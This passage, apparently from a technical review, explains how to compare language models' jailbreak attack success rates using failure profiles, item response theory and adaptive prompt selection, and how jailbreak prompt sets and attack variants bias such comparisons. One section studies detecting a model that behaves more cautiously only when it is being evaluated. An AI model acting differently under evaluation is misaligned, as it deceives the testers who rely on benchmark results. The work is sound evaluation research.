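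Buyers can't always tell which of these they are getting, but failure profiles may help. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and searched the other 75 models for the one from the same run. The model with the closest failure profile was the correct match every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. Profiles were much worse for identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar base model, which succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts.

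Changing the safety data makes it much harder to match a model to its training run. With all the prompts, the method still matched all 12 models correctly, but some of the margins were tiny. With 50 prompts, it was right only 14% of the time. New safety training could therefore cause a poor match, so a poor match is weak evidence that a developer has changed the base model.

### Equal models that respond differently to further training

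Even models that share nearly all of their pretraining can have equal refusal rates and then diverge. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches from one partly trained 1-billion-parameter model. Each branch trained on a different kind of text for a final 500 million tokens (words or parts of words), about 1% of what the model had already seen. One branch saw ordinary web text, and another saw harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six then received identical instruction training, which included examples of refusals.

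At that point the branches were within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Lu and colleagues then trained them all on the same 60,000 pairs of better and worse answers, chosen mainly for helpfulness. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the web-text branch and by 24.0 points in the safety-text branch. A second kind of training, which rewarded correct arithmetic, lowered it by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and by 6.1 points in the safety-text branch.

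The order of the text mattered as well as its content. When Lu and colleagues trained two further branches on the same safety and web text in opposite orders, the one trained on the safety text last kept more of its refusals on all three sets of harmful requests. The difference between the web and safety branches also shrank as the amount of final text fell relative to the earlier training, from 9.1 points at 1% to 3.0 points at 0.1% and about 0.5 points at 0.01%. Lu and colleagues did not test a final portion of 1% at the end of a full-length run.

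The safety-text branch refused more often, but this did not clearly make it safer. It also refused more harmless requests, and a harmful-content classifier found at most a weak difference between the two branches' answers.

Lu and colleagues compared the branches' average refusal rates but not their failures on individual prompts, so the branches may already have been failing on different prompts when their averages matched. The averages are still a warning for a buyer who plans to fine-tune the chosen model. If A and B both have an attack success rate of 30% today, the same fine-tuning could leave them several points apart, and the buyer could find this out only by testing the fine-tuned models.

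## What item response theory says about two models with equal rates

An attack success rate gives every prompt the same weight. Item response theory, which comes from school exams and other tests of people, can weight prompts differently. It predicts each result from the test-taker's ability and properties of the item. In a jailbreak test, the models are the test-takers, the prompts are the items, and a safe response counts as a pass, so a higher ability means more safe responses.

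### The two-parameter model

The simplest version gives each prompt a difficulty *b*, on the same scale as a language model's ability *t*. The chance of a safe response depends only on the distance between them:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*t* − *b*)))

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. These values come from the one-parameter, or Rasch, model, which *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses to compare how well language models handle cultural knowledge in different languages.

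The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a*, which sets how sharply the result depends on ability:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*t* − *b*)))

A language model with an ability of 1 has a 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88 chance of responding safely to a prompt with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. If the discrimination is 0.5 instead, the chance is 0.62. For a less safe model with an ability of −1, the chances are 0.12 and 0.38. The prompt with a discrimination of 2 therefore separates the two models by 76 percentage points, and the prompt with a discrimination of 0.5 separates them by 24. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that low discrimination means that even some high-ability models failed the item.

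Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from the response matrix. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Land and Bikel (2026) note in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that the predictions don't change if you add the same number to every ability and difficulty, or if you multiply them all by a positive number and divide every discrimination by that number. An ability of 2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other models in the same fit.

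Both versions assume that a single trait underlies all the results. They also assume local independence, which means that for a given ability, the result on one prompt gives no information about the result on another. This lets the software multiply the probabilities for separate prompts. Grouped prompts, such as one request placed inside ten attacks, may violate local independence.

### Equal rates and unequal abilities

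To estimate a language model's ability, the software multiplies the probabilities of all its results and looks for the value of *t* that makes the product largest. After taking logarithms, the results and the ability appear together in only one term, which is *t* multiplied by the sum of the discriminations of the prompts the model passed. The best estimate is the ability at which

sum of *a* over the prompts passed = sum of *a* × P(safe) over all prompts

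In the Rasch model every prompt has the same discrimination, so the left side of the equation is the number of prompts passed. Two language models that pass the same number of prompts in the same test therefore get the same ability estimate, whichever prompts they passed. Models A and B each gave 140 safe responses to the 200 prompts, so their Rasch ability estimates are equal.

In the two-parameter model, the prompts matter. Suppose four prompts have discriminations of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.4. A language model that passes the first two has a weighted sum of 3.5, and one that passes the last two has a sum of 0.9, although both have passed 50%. If all four difficulties are 0, their estimated abilities are about 0.96 and −0.96. (With only four prompts, each estimate has a standard error of about 1.1, so this gap could easily be chance.)

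The weighting makes sense if the discriminations are right, because failing a prompt that separates safe models from unsafe ones is stronger evidence of low ability than failing one that safe and unsafe models fail almost equally often. The 128 prompts on which A and B had the same result don't affect which of them ranks higher. The two-parameter model ranks A higher if the 36 prompts that only A passed have a larger total discrimination than the 36 that only B passed.

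In practice, the weights rarely change a ranking much. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks. On each benchmark, the rank correlation between ability and the unweighted share of safe responses was between 0.97 and 1.00.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found larger gaps in ability between models with similar rates. They sent 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 16 commercial models, most of them at four sampling settings, and collected ten responses to each prompt. When two different models had failure rates within 1% of each other, their abilities differed by an average of 0.47, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Abilities at two settings of the same model differed by 0.04.

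Discrimination is probably not the main reason for these gaps, since leaving it out of the two-parameter model made little difference to the abilities (the two versions had a correlation of 0.977). The rates cover all ten languages, but the ability in this study describes a model's safety in English, with separate adjustments for the other languages. Two models can therefore have the same overall rate but different abilities if one is weaker in English and the other in Swahili.

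### What equal ability implies

In both versions, two language models with the same ability must have the same failure probability on every prompt, because *t* is the only term in the formula that describes the language model. If the formula gives each model's own chance of a safe response, A and B should disagree only as often as two responses from the same model to the same prompt do. If their abilities differ, the model with the higher ability must be safer on every prompt, so A can't be safer on one prompt while B is safer on another.

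If repeated responses show that A nearly always fails on one prompt that B handles safely, and B nearly always fails on another that A handles safely, a single ability can't describe both models. Either the test measures more than one trait, or some prompts are harder for one model than for another of the same ability, which psychologists call differential item functioning. A judge that misreads one model's style of refusal also produces differential item functioning.

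When an item response model is fitted to ordinary benchmark data, with one response from each model to each prompt, the fitted probability may describe the share of models at a given ability that pass the prompt, rather than how often any one of them would pass if asked again. A good fit doesn't rule this out.

### More than one trait

In multidimensional versions, each language model has several abilities, and each prompt has a discrimination for each ability. Suppose half of a test's prompts depend only on the ability to refuse dangerous requests and the other half only on the ability to withhold copyrighted text. Every prompt has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2 for the ability it depends on. Model A has abilities of 1 and 0, in that order, and model B has abilities of 0 and 1.

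A then fails on 12% of the dangerous requests and 50% of the copyright ones, and B's rates are the reverse. Both have an attack success rate of 31%. A and B get different results on 50% of prompts, while two runs of the same model differ on about 35%. The extra disagreement comes entirely from the second trait.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for separate traits across their eight benchmarks, using 192 language models. They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave eight abilities for each of the 134 language models with complete results. Then they checked how few factors could account for the correlations between those abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two 69% and three 77%.

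| Factor | Benchmarks | How responses were judged |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Similarity to reference answers; trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching fixed phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. Models' abilities on it correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with their abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Averaging such benchmarks can give the same score to models that behave in opposite ways. For example, a model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything would both score 50% on an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests.

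The names of the factors are less certain than the conclusion that there is more than one factor. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, yet it falls in the truthfulness group. The groups also correspond to the judges used to score the benchmarks. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by matching phrases, so their shared factor may partly reflect that method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the pattern, not as established traits.

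The number of factors is also uncertain. Two standard checks indicated three factors, but one variant indicated two. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted multidimensional models directly to all the items, one measure of fit was best with two traits, while predictions for unseen language models improved clearly up to three. They regard at least two as well established.

A single benchmark can also mix traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) studied the results of 81 language models on 398 HarmBench prompts from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. HarmBench has direct requests, requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the results at a time and tried to predict them. The best statistical model with one trait gave the actual results a geometric mean probability of 72%, compared with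 77% for a model with a separate trait for each type of request.

Most of that gain seems to come from the copyright requests. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Without the copyright prompts, a second trait raised the average probability only from 75% to 76%, although it helped in all five splits of the data. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it.

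Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about their own test, finding that a single trait worked well. The strongest common pattern in the results accounted for 7.4 times as much variance as the second, well above their minimum ratio of 3. They also checked local independence by measuring the correlations left between prompts after accounting for ability. These correlations averaged 0.027 within a category of harm, far below the usual warning level of 0.2.

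The two findings can be reconciled. Zhang and colleagues used a test with no copyright category, and the models they tested included several versions of Grok with failure rates as high as 28%, while no GPT, Claude or DeepSeek configuration exceeded 7%. A large gap between one model family and the rest would produce a strong first factor on its own. On a second dataset, the ratio was only 3.3.

A tester can look for separate traits in just two language models by holding the fitted difficulties and discriminations fixed and re-estimating each model's ability within each category of prompt. Land and Bikel did this for 114 models on tests of knowledge and preference. Reward models, which score other models' answers, did better than their average at judging which of two answers people prefer, and worse on mathematics.

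### Prompts that work differently for different models

Tests for differential item functioning compare groups of test-takers with the same ability. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) describes the two classic methods. The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability and compares the groups' pass rates within each band. Logistic regression predicts each result from ability and checks whether adding group membership improves the prediction.

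Stewart and colleagues used both methods to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench. When they matched models on overall ability, the Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 13 prompts and logistic regression flagged 17. The cut-off was strict enough that only 5% of simulations with no difference between developers produced any flags. When they instead matched models on ability within each type of request, the totals fell to 1 and 2.

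The simplest explanation is that the developers' models differed in how well they handled the three types of request, and that using a single ability score made this look like differences on individual prompts. However, an ability score based only on copyright prompts also includes any real difference between developers on copyright, so adjusting for it removes that difference. The groups are also small, and models from one developer share training methods, so 11 Anthropic models provide less evidence than 11 unrelated models would.

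A difference in average safety doesn't count as differential functioning. Stewart and colleagues also compared closed models, which passed 78% of prompts on average, with open-weight models, which passed 51%. After they matched the models on ability, neither method flagged any prompts.

The same prompt can work differently in different languages. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the prompt with the largest effects asked how to hot-wire a car. Its Bengali translation asked how to warm one up, and only 43% of responses to it counted as safe. Six of the 50 most extreme combinations of prompt and language were severe mistranslations. Models also differed in which language they failed in most often. For 22 of the 61 model configurations, including every version of Grok, it was English, whereas GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. An English-only test could therefore rank two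 such models differently from a test in ten languages.

A prompt that one model saw in training is another example. Xiao and Cheng wanted to know whether leaked exam questions distort leaderboards, but they couldn't just compare models that might have seen the questions with models that could not have. In one set of 12 models, none was old enough to rule out having seen the questions for 9 of 11 benchmarks. In a larger set, the older models were also much weaker.

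One study compared how models did on each question with how they did on a paraphrase. Models deliberately trained on leaked questions did 18.7 percentage points better on the original wording than on the paraphrase, after subtracting the same gap for the model they started from. Models trained only on legitimate material showed no such advantage. Among 47 public models, switching to paraphrases barely changed the ranking (correlation 0.997).

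These were knowledge tests, but a tester who suspects that B's developer trained it on published jailbreak prompts can reword the prompts in the same way. The tester also needs a comparison model known not to have seen the prompts, because a new wording may be easier or harder for every model. On one of Xiao and Cheng's benchmarks, even clean models lost about 21 points on the paraphrases.

Item response theory can also help find items with the wrong answer key. Land and Bikel looked for questions that stronger models were marked wrong on more often than weaker ones. Of the 200 they flagged most strongly, 95% were mislabelled, according to reference labels from a language model. The method may miss harmless prompts in a jailbreak test, though, because a model that refuses nearly everything also passes those prompts, which can make them look like good measures of safety.

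All these methods need groups of test-takers or many models to compare. With only models A and B, a tester has to rely on repeated responses to the disputed prompts.

### Unusual patterns of results

Two language models with equal rates and equal abilities can differ in how plausible their results are. Suppose four prompts have Rasch difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and each model passes two of them. Both get an ability of 0. The probability of passing only the two easiest prompts is 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88 = 0.41, while the probability of passing only the two hardest is 0.12 × 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.12 = 0.001.

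Person-fit statistics measure how surprising a pattern of responses is for a test-taker of a given ability. The most common one, *l*_z, takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracts the value expected at that ability and divides by the standard deviation. It is 0.9 for the first model and −4.5 for the second. In exams for people, a very low value can be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

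Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether *l*_z could detect a language model that behaves more cautiously when it is being evaluated. Their system prompt told each model that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. For some models this applied to every prompt, for others only to the category of harm where they were weakest, and for others only when a trigger phrase appeared. All the models answered 196 direct requests from HarmBench.

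| When the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person fit | Typical change in ability |
|---|---|---|
| On every prompt | 35% | +1.69 |
| In its weakest category | 90% | +0.24 to +0.35 |
| When a trigger phrase appeared | 97% | +0.24 to +0.35 |

Selective caution is easier to detect than uniform caution because the model passes hard prompts in one part of the test while failing easier ones elsewhere. A model that is more cautious on every prompt looks like an ordinary model with higher ability. Comparing its ability on a 40-prompt test with an earlier estimate caught 84% of those cases. Combining that comparison with a check for inconsistent results within the test caught 94% to 97% of cases of each kind of caution.

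Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used results from 171 models to set the cut-off at −0.87, which would also have flagged 10% of ordinary models. The standard normal distribution would have put it at −1.28, but *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains that *l*_z doesn't follow that distribution when ability is itself an estimate. The experiment had only about 30 runs of each kind, all using instructions. A model trained to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch.

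If B has the same attack success rate as A but a much lower *l*_z, a tester should read B's failures on prompts that most other models handle safely. B may have changed its behaviour for the test, but a second trait or unusual training data could also cause the low value. Weak models also produce odd response patterns more often, as *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) found on medical exam questions. Because *l*_z compares each model with the general order of difficulty and not with the other model, A and B can both have normal values and still fail on different prompts.

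### Abilities near the ceiling

When almost every model is safe on almost every prompt, attack success rates cluster near zero. Spagliardi and colleagues argue that item response theory can still separate such models. On the 1,000-prompt Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 language models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, yet their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. They point out that models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units of ability.

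The plain scores already separate those two models. A score of 0.957 means 43 failures in 1,000, and a score of 0.999 means one. Most of the gap in ability arises because the ability scale stretches score differences near 0% and 100%. The table shows this for a simplified test in which all 1,000 prompts have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.

| Share of safe responses | Failures | Estimated ability | Standard error |
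|---|---|---|---|
| 0.957 | 43 | 3.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.990 | 10 | 4.6 | 0.32 |
| 0.997 | 3 | 5.8 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 6.9 | 1.00 |

The first and last rows differ by 3.8 units, although the calculation uses only the number of failures. The estimates also become less precise as ability increases. The information from a prompt is proportional to *a*² × P(safe) × (1 − P(safe)), which is close to zero when a safe response is almost certain. In the simplified test, the total information is roughly the expected number of failures. One failure and three failures give abilities 1.1 units apart, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.2.

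The top estimates also depend on an assumption. A language model with no failures would have an infinite ability, so Spagliardi and colleagues used a prior, a starting assumption that abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It pulls every estimate towards 0. With this prior, their formula implies that

ability = expected weighted failures − actual weighted failures

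where each failure counts in proportion to the prompt's discrimination. At an ability of 6.06, the fitted model therefore predicts 6.06 more weighted failures than occurred. If the discriminations were all 1 and the language model had failed once, it would predict about seven failures. A wider prior would have put this ability higher, with no change in the responses.

If two models each fail on one prompt in 1,000, their rates are equal, and any gap between their abilities depends only on the discriminations of those two prompts. One mistake by the judge could reverse that gap. Stewart and colleagues, who used results from the same leaderboard, left out the Anthropic Red Team benchmark because nearly every model passed nearly every prompt.

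### Few test-takers and many prompts

The discriminations are often uncertain too, because the safety studies here have between 29 and 192 language models, whereas exams for people may have thousands of test-takers. For the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, Spagliardi and colleagues estimated 2,000 difficulties and discriminations from 77 results per prompt. If only one language model failed on a prompt, the prompt's estimated discrimination depends largely on which model failed.

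If a prompt happens to divide the models perfectly by ability, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this instability by splitting their models at random into two halves and fitting each half separately. They picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked their values in the second. These prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

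A tester who finds that A and B have equal rates but different abilities can check the gap with the same kind of split, estimating the discriminations separately from each half of the models. A and B are best left out of both halves, so that their own results don't affect the weights. If A has the higher ability with one set of discriminations and B with the other, the gap is probably noise.

The models in a fit are rarely independent, so their effective number is even smaller. Land and Bikel dropped models until no two had results that correlated at 0.8 or more. Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations came from only 16 underlying models, though refitting with one configuration per model gave almost the same ranking.

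Discriminations also transfer poorly to new conditions. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 language models the same mathematics problems in 11 languages and fitted a two-parameter item response model for each language. The average rank correlation between two languages was 0.48 for difficulty but only about 0.10 for discrimination. Within one language, estimates from two halves of the language models agreed well, so noise alone doesn't explain the low correlation. Discrimination weights from an English test may therefore be a poor guide to which of two models is safer in Thai.

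Researchers disagree about whether safety data justify separate discriminations. AIC and BIC scores improve with closer fit but include a penalty for each extra parameter, which is 2 for AIC and the logarithm of the sample size for BIC, or about 5.1 for 170 language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the two-parameter model was better by AIC on all eight benchmarks, while the Rasch model was better by BIC on seven. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight.

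They chose the two-parameter model, partly because the fitted discriminations within each benchmark varied about tenfold. That variation supports the choice less than it seems to, because some of it is the same noise that disappeared when they split the models into two halves. Zhang and colleagues, who had ten responses per prompt, found the two-parameter model better by both criteria.

The choice between the Rasch and two-parameter models matters more when comparing AI models with equal rates than for most other comparisons. Under the Rasch model, A and B are equally safe by definition if they pass the same number of prompts from the same set, but the two-parameter model will almost always rate one of them safer. A tester who reports such a difference should give its standard error and say whether it holds under a new set of discriminations.

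## Choosing prompts and attacks for a comparison

In the running example, models A and B each fail on 30% of the 200 prompts, but a tester could get very different results by using only some of those prompts. Keeping only the 72 on which the models disagreed would raise both attack success rates to 50% and the disagreement rate from 36% to 100%. Keeping only the other 128 would lower both attack success rates to 19% and the disagreement rate to zero. The two models would have equal attack success rates on either subset, as they do on the full set.

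Ordinary ways of choosing prompts skew a comparison in the same directions as those two tests. Testers often drop prompts that every model passes or every model fails, because these change every score equally and so can't affect a ranking. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such prompts, along with unanswered ones, which cut their collection from 5,255 items to 5,067. Dropping prompts with unanimous results raises the disagreement rate for every pair of models. It also hides any prompt that every model fails, which a developer would want to know about. A tester who drops prompts should therefore report how many of each kind they dropped.

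### Fisher information

To make a test cheaper, testers can go further and keep only the prompts that reveal most about a model's ability. In the two-parameter model, where *a* is a prompt's discrimination and P is the chance of a safe response, the usual measure is Fisher information:

information = *a*² × P × (1 − P)

A prompt's information is highest when P is 0.5, which happens when the model's ability equals the prompt's difficulty. At that point, a prompt with a discrimination of 2 has an information of 4 × 0.25 = 1. A prompt with a discrimination of 0.5 has an information of only 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so sixteen of them are needed to match the first. If the model's ability is two units above the difficulty, P is 0.98 and the first prompt's information falls to 0.07.

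Information adds up across prompts, and the standard error of an ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total, so sixteen prompts with an information of 1 each give a standard error of about 0.25.

One way to use this is to give every model the same fixed subset of prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues tried several rules for selecting the subset. The simplest adds up each prompt's information across a group of training models and keeps the prompts with the highest totals. Another adds one prompt at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the combined standard error for the training models. With 51 prompts from the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, the first rule's ranking correlated with the full ranking at 0.68, and the second's at 0.87. The simple rule probably does worse because it can pick many prompts that are informative about the same few models.

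An adaptive test chooses prompts separately for each model. It starts from an ability estimate of 0, sends the most informative prompt at that ability, updates the estimate and repeats. Suppose the first prompt has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, and the model passes. With a standard normal prior, the estimate rises to 0.52. The next prompt has a difficulty of 0.5 and the same discrimination, and the model fails, which lowers the estimate to 0.16. The two results reduce the standard error from 1 to about 0.59. The test stops after a set number of prompts.

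### How much a short test recovers

Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated the prompts on some of their models and tested the method on ten others. They repeated this for 70 to 100 random splits. The table shows how many prompts the adaptive test needed for its ranking to correlate at 0.90 with the ranking from the full benchmark, and how well the same number of randomly chosen prompts did.

| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Adaptive prompts needed for 0.90 | Correlation with as many random prompts |
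|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |

On the first four benchmarks, the adaptive test cut the number of prompts by 80% to 99.9%. On HarmBench, random prompts did just as well. On SafetyBench, about 556 random prompts were enough for 0.90, while the adaptive test reached only 0.82 after 3,000. Only 29 models were tested on SafetyBench, which left 19 for estimating the properties of more than 11,000 prompts. Many of the prompts that looked most informative may therefore have looked that way by chance.

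Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested their methods on models left out of the calibration. About ten adaptively chosen prompts recovered the model rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, using 97% to 99% fewer prompts than the full benchmarks. The estimated scores had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random prompts. With 25 prompts, this advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50 prompts, random subsets estimated scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

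Spagliardi and colleagues found that random prompts caught up with adaptively chosen ones at about the same point on AIR-Bench. They attribute this to the small number of highly discriminating prompts. An adaptive test soon uses these up, and a larger random sample is likely to include some of them.

A rank correlation of 0.94 is little evidence that a short test correctly orders two models with nearly equal scores. Suppose the test ranks ten models but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. All five pairs are in the wrong order, yet the rank correlation is still 0.94. Models A and B have equal rates, so they would be neighbours in any such ranking.

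The estimated scores are too imprecise to settle the question. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-prompt test for each of the three factors they found, and the typical error in a model's score was 4 to 7 percentage points. If the errors for A and B were independent, the typical error in the difference between their scores would be about 6 to 9 points.

Calibration has to be repeated as models change because, as Spagliardi and colleagues stress, a prompt's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models were tested. They recommend the method for benchmarks that testers will run on many models, and recommend using the full benchmark for a single comparison or a small set of prompts.

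### What a short test leaves out

A subset of prompts that reproduces a ranking of models may not preserve which prompts break which model. A prompt that breaks some of the safest models but fails on some of the least safe has low discrimination, so a selection rule based on Fisher information drops it early. Weaknesses specific to A or B are likely to appear on such prompts.

Once A and B give different results on a prompt in an adaptive test, their ability estimates diverge, and the test may give them different prompts from then on. The tester can still compare their abilities, but can count disagreements only on the prompts that both models received.

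A random sample of prompts is better for comparing failure profiles, preferably with a fixed share from each category of harm. It gives an unbiased estimate of the disagreement rate on the full benchmark. If that rate is 36%, a sample of 200 prompts will estimate it to within about ±7 points, and a sample of 50 to within about ±13. Running fewer prompts also lets the tester collect repeated responses to each one.

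### Averages that cancel

Averaging scores on harmful and harmless requests can hide the difference between a strict model and a lenient one. For example, a strict model might refuse 90% of harmful requests on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but answer only 30% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of (90 + 90 + 30) / 3 = 70. A lenient model that refuses 60% of the harmful requests on both benchmarks and answers 90% of the harmless ones has the same average, (60 + 60 + 90) / 3 = 70.

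The two models' averages differ once the OR-Bench-Hard score is reversed to count refusals, as the other two scores do. The strict model then averages (90 + 90 + 70) / 3 = 83, and the lenient model averages (60 + 60 + 10) / 3 = 43.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect of this reversal on real models. Without it, the models' abilities on the three benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.18, and the ranking from 25 adaptive prompts correlated at 0.79 with the ranking from the full average. With it, the average correlation was 0.78, and the 25-prompt ranking correlated at 0.96 with the full ranking. When benchmarks point in opposite directions, averaging cancels much of the difference between models, so noise has more influence on the differences that remain.

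The same reversal helped with an average of all eight benchmarks. With 25 random prompts, it raised recovery of the ranking from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any item-selection method achieved over random sampling.

However, the reversed average only measures how strict a model is, so a model that refused every request would get the highest possible score. A buyer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones needs both scores, reported separately.

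### Prompts that come from one model

Attackers usually develop jailbreaks against a particular model and keep the ones that work. If a tester then uses these prompts to compare that model with another, the comparison is biased against the first model.

In the running example, if the tester keeps only the 60 prompts on which A failed, A's attack success rate on this set is 100% by construction. B fails on 24 of the 60, or 40%. Keeping only B's failures would swap these rates. The last column of the table shows what a new run of either model would give if A and B were the same model, which fails 40% of the time on 150 of the prompts and never on the other 50.

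| Prompts kept | A, first run | B, first run | Either model, new run, if they are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| The 60 that broke A | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| The 60 that broke B | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| The 96 that broke at least one | 63% | 63% | 40% |

Model A's attack success rate on the 60 prompts chosen from its own failures can fall from 100% to 40% when its responses are sampled again, with no change to the model. Each prompt was included because A failed on it once, but some of those failures happened by chance and won't all recur in a new sample. If A always gave the same answer to a given prompt, its rate would stay at 100%.

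Chang and colleagues avoided this problem when they measured how well one model's most effective prompts worked on another. They chose the top tenth of prompts using half of the first model's responses and calculated that model's failure rate from the other half. This removes the effect of luck, but the prompts still favour the second model if the two have different weaknesses.

Some automated attacks rewrite each request until model A complies. Sending the final versions to model B introduces the same bias. Running the attack separately on each model is fairer, but the models then receive different prompts, so the tester can't compare their results prompt by prompt.

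### One set from several models

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They ran existing attacks on four small development models, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, and pooled the resulting prompts. They selected 500 of these according to how many of the development models each one broke, then sent those 500 to other models not used in the selection.

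Prompts that broke several development models had an average attack success rate of 81.8% on ten new models, compared with 53.1% for 500 random prompts from the pool. But they were worse at telling models apart, giving non-overlapping 95% intervals for 71.1% of the pairs of models, compared with 86.7% for the random prompts. A third method, which took the most effective prompts for each request in turn, had a success rate of 73.3% and separated 84.4% of pairs.

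When attacks succeed on most prompts, two models also can't disagree on many of them. Llama 3.1 70B failed on 93.8% of the most effective prompts, and two models that each failed on 94% could disagree on at most 12%.

Zhang and colleagues checked for bias by removing the two Llama models from the development group, rebuilding the benchmark and retesting two other Llama models. They then did the same for Gemma, which had one model in the development group.

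| Family removed | Model tested | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B with an added defence | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% |

They found no evidence of significant bias towards the development families. All four rates fell, as they would if the original set had been slightly biased against those families. But removing development models makes the benchmark less effective overall, which would also lower the rates. Three of the four models had rates so close to 100% that a bias would have been hard to detect.

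Rankings were also fairly stable. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in five ways, between one and four of the 45 model pairs changed order. The largest change came when they used none of the original prompts. This supports using such a set to rank models, but the researchers compared overall rates and didn't examine which prompts each model failed on.

A tester comparing models A and B can develop the attacks on several other models that aren't closely related to either. If that isn't possible, the tester can develop the same number of prompts on A and on B and report the results for each set separately.

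### Variants of one attack

A named attack is usually a family of variants that differ in details such as wording or length. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested two such families on 100 HarmBench requests. One uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and the other disguises the request with an encoding. They define union coverage as the share of requests for which at least one tested variant succeeds. Union coverage exceeded the success rate of the best single variant by 18 to 33 percentage points in five combinations of attack and model.

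Two models can have equal success rates for every variant but very different union coverage. Suppose three variants each succeed on 30% of requests against both A and B. Union coverage is 30% for A if all three succeed on the same requests, and 90% for B if they succeed on entirely different ones.

Part of the gain from combining versions of an attack may come from making more attempts. Against the model Mistral 7B, the three main versions of the rewriting attack succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 88%. If their successes had been independent, at least one would have succeeded on about 93%. The successes were close to independent, which could mean that each version works on its own set of requests, or that each success depends heavily on chance. If chance is the explanation, three attempts with the best version would also succeed on well over 69%. Trying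 each version several times on each request would distinguish the two explanations.

Judge errors accumulate over variants as they do over repeated attempts. With the encoding attack's 36 variants, a false positive rate of 1% would by itself produce a union coverage of about 30%. This matters most for Llama 3.1 8B, where the average variant succeeded on only 2.7% of requests but union coverage was 43%.

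Maple and colleagues recommend that researchers list every variant they tested and report the rate for each, the best and average rates, and the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeded. The average can be far below the best. For the encoding attack on Mistral 7B, the best variant succeeded on 81% of requests, while the variants averaged 16%. Choosing the variant that works best on model A would bring back source-model bias, since the strongest attack on one model is often not the strongest on another.

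### Single prompts and conversations

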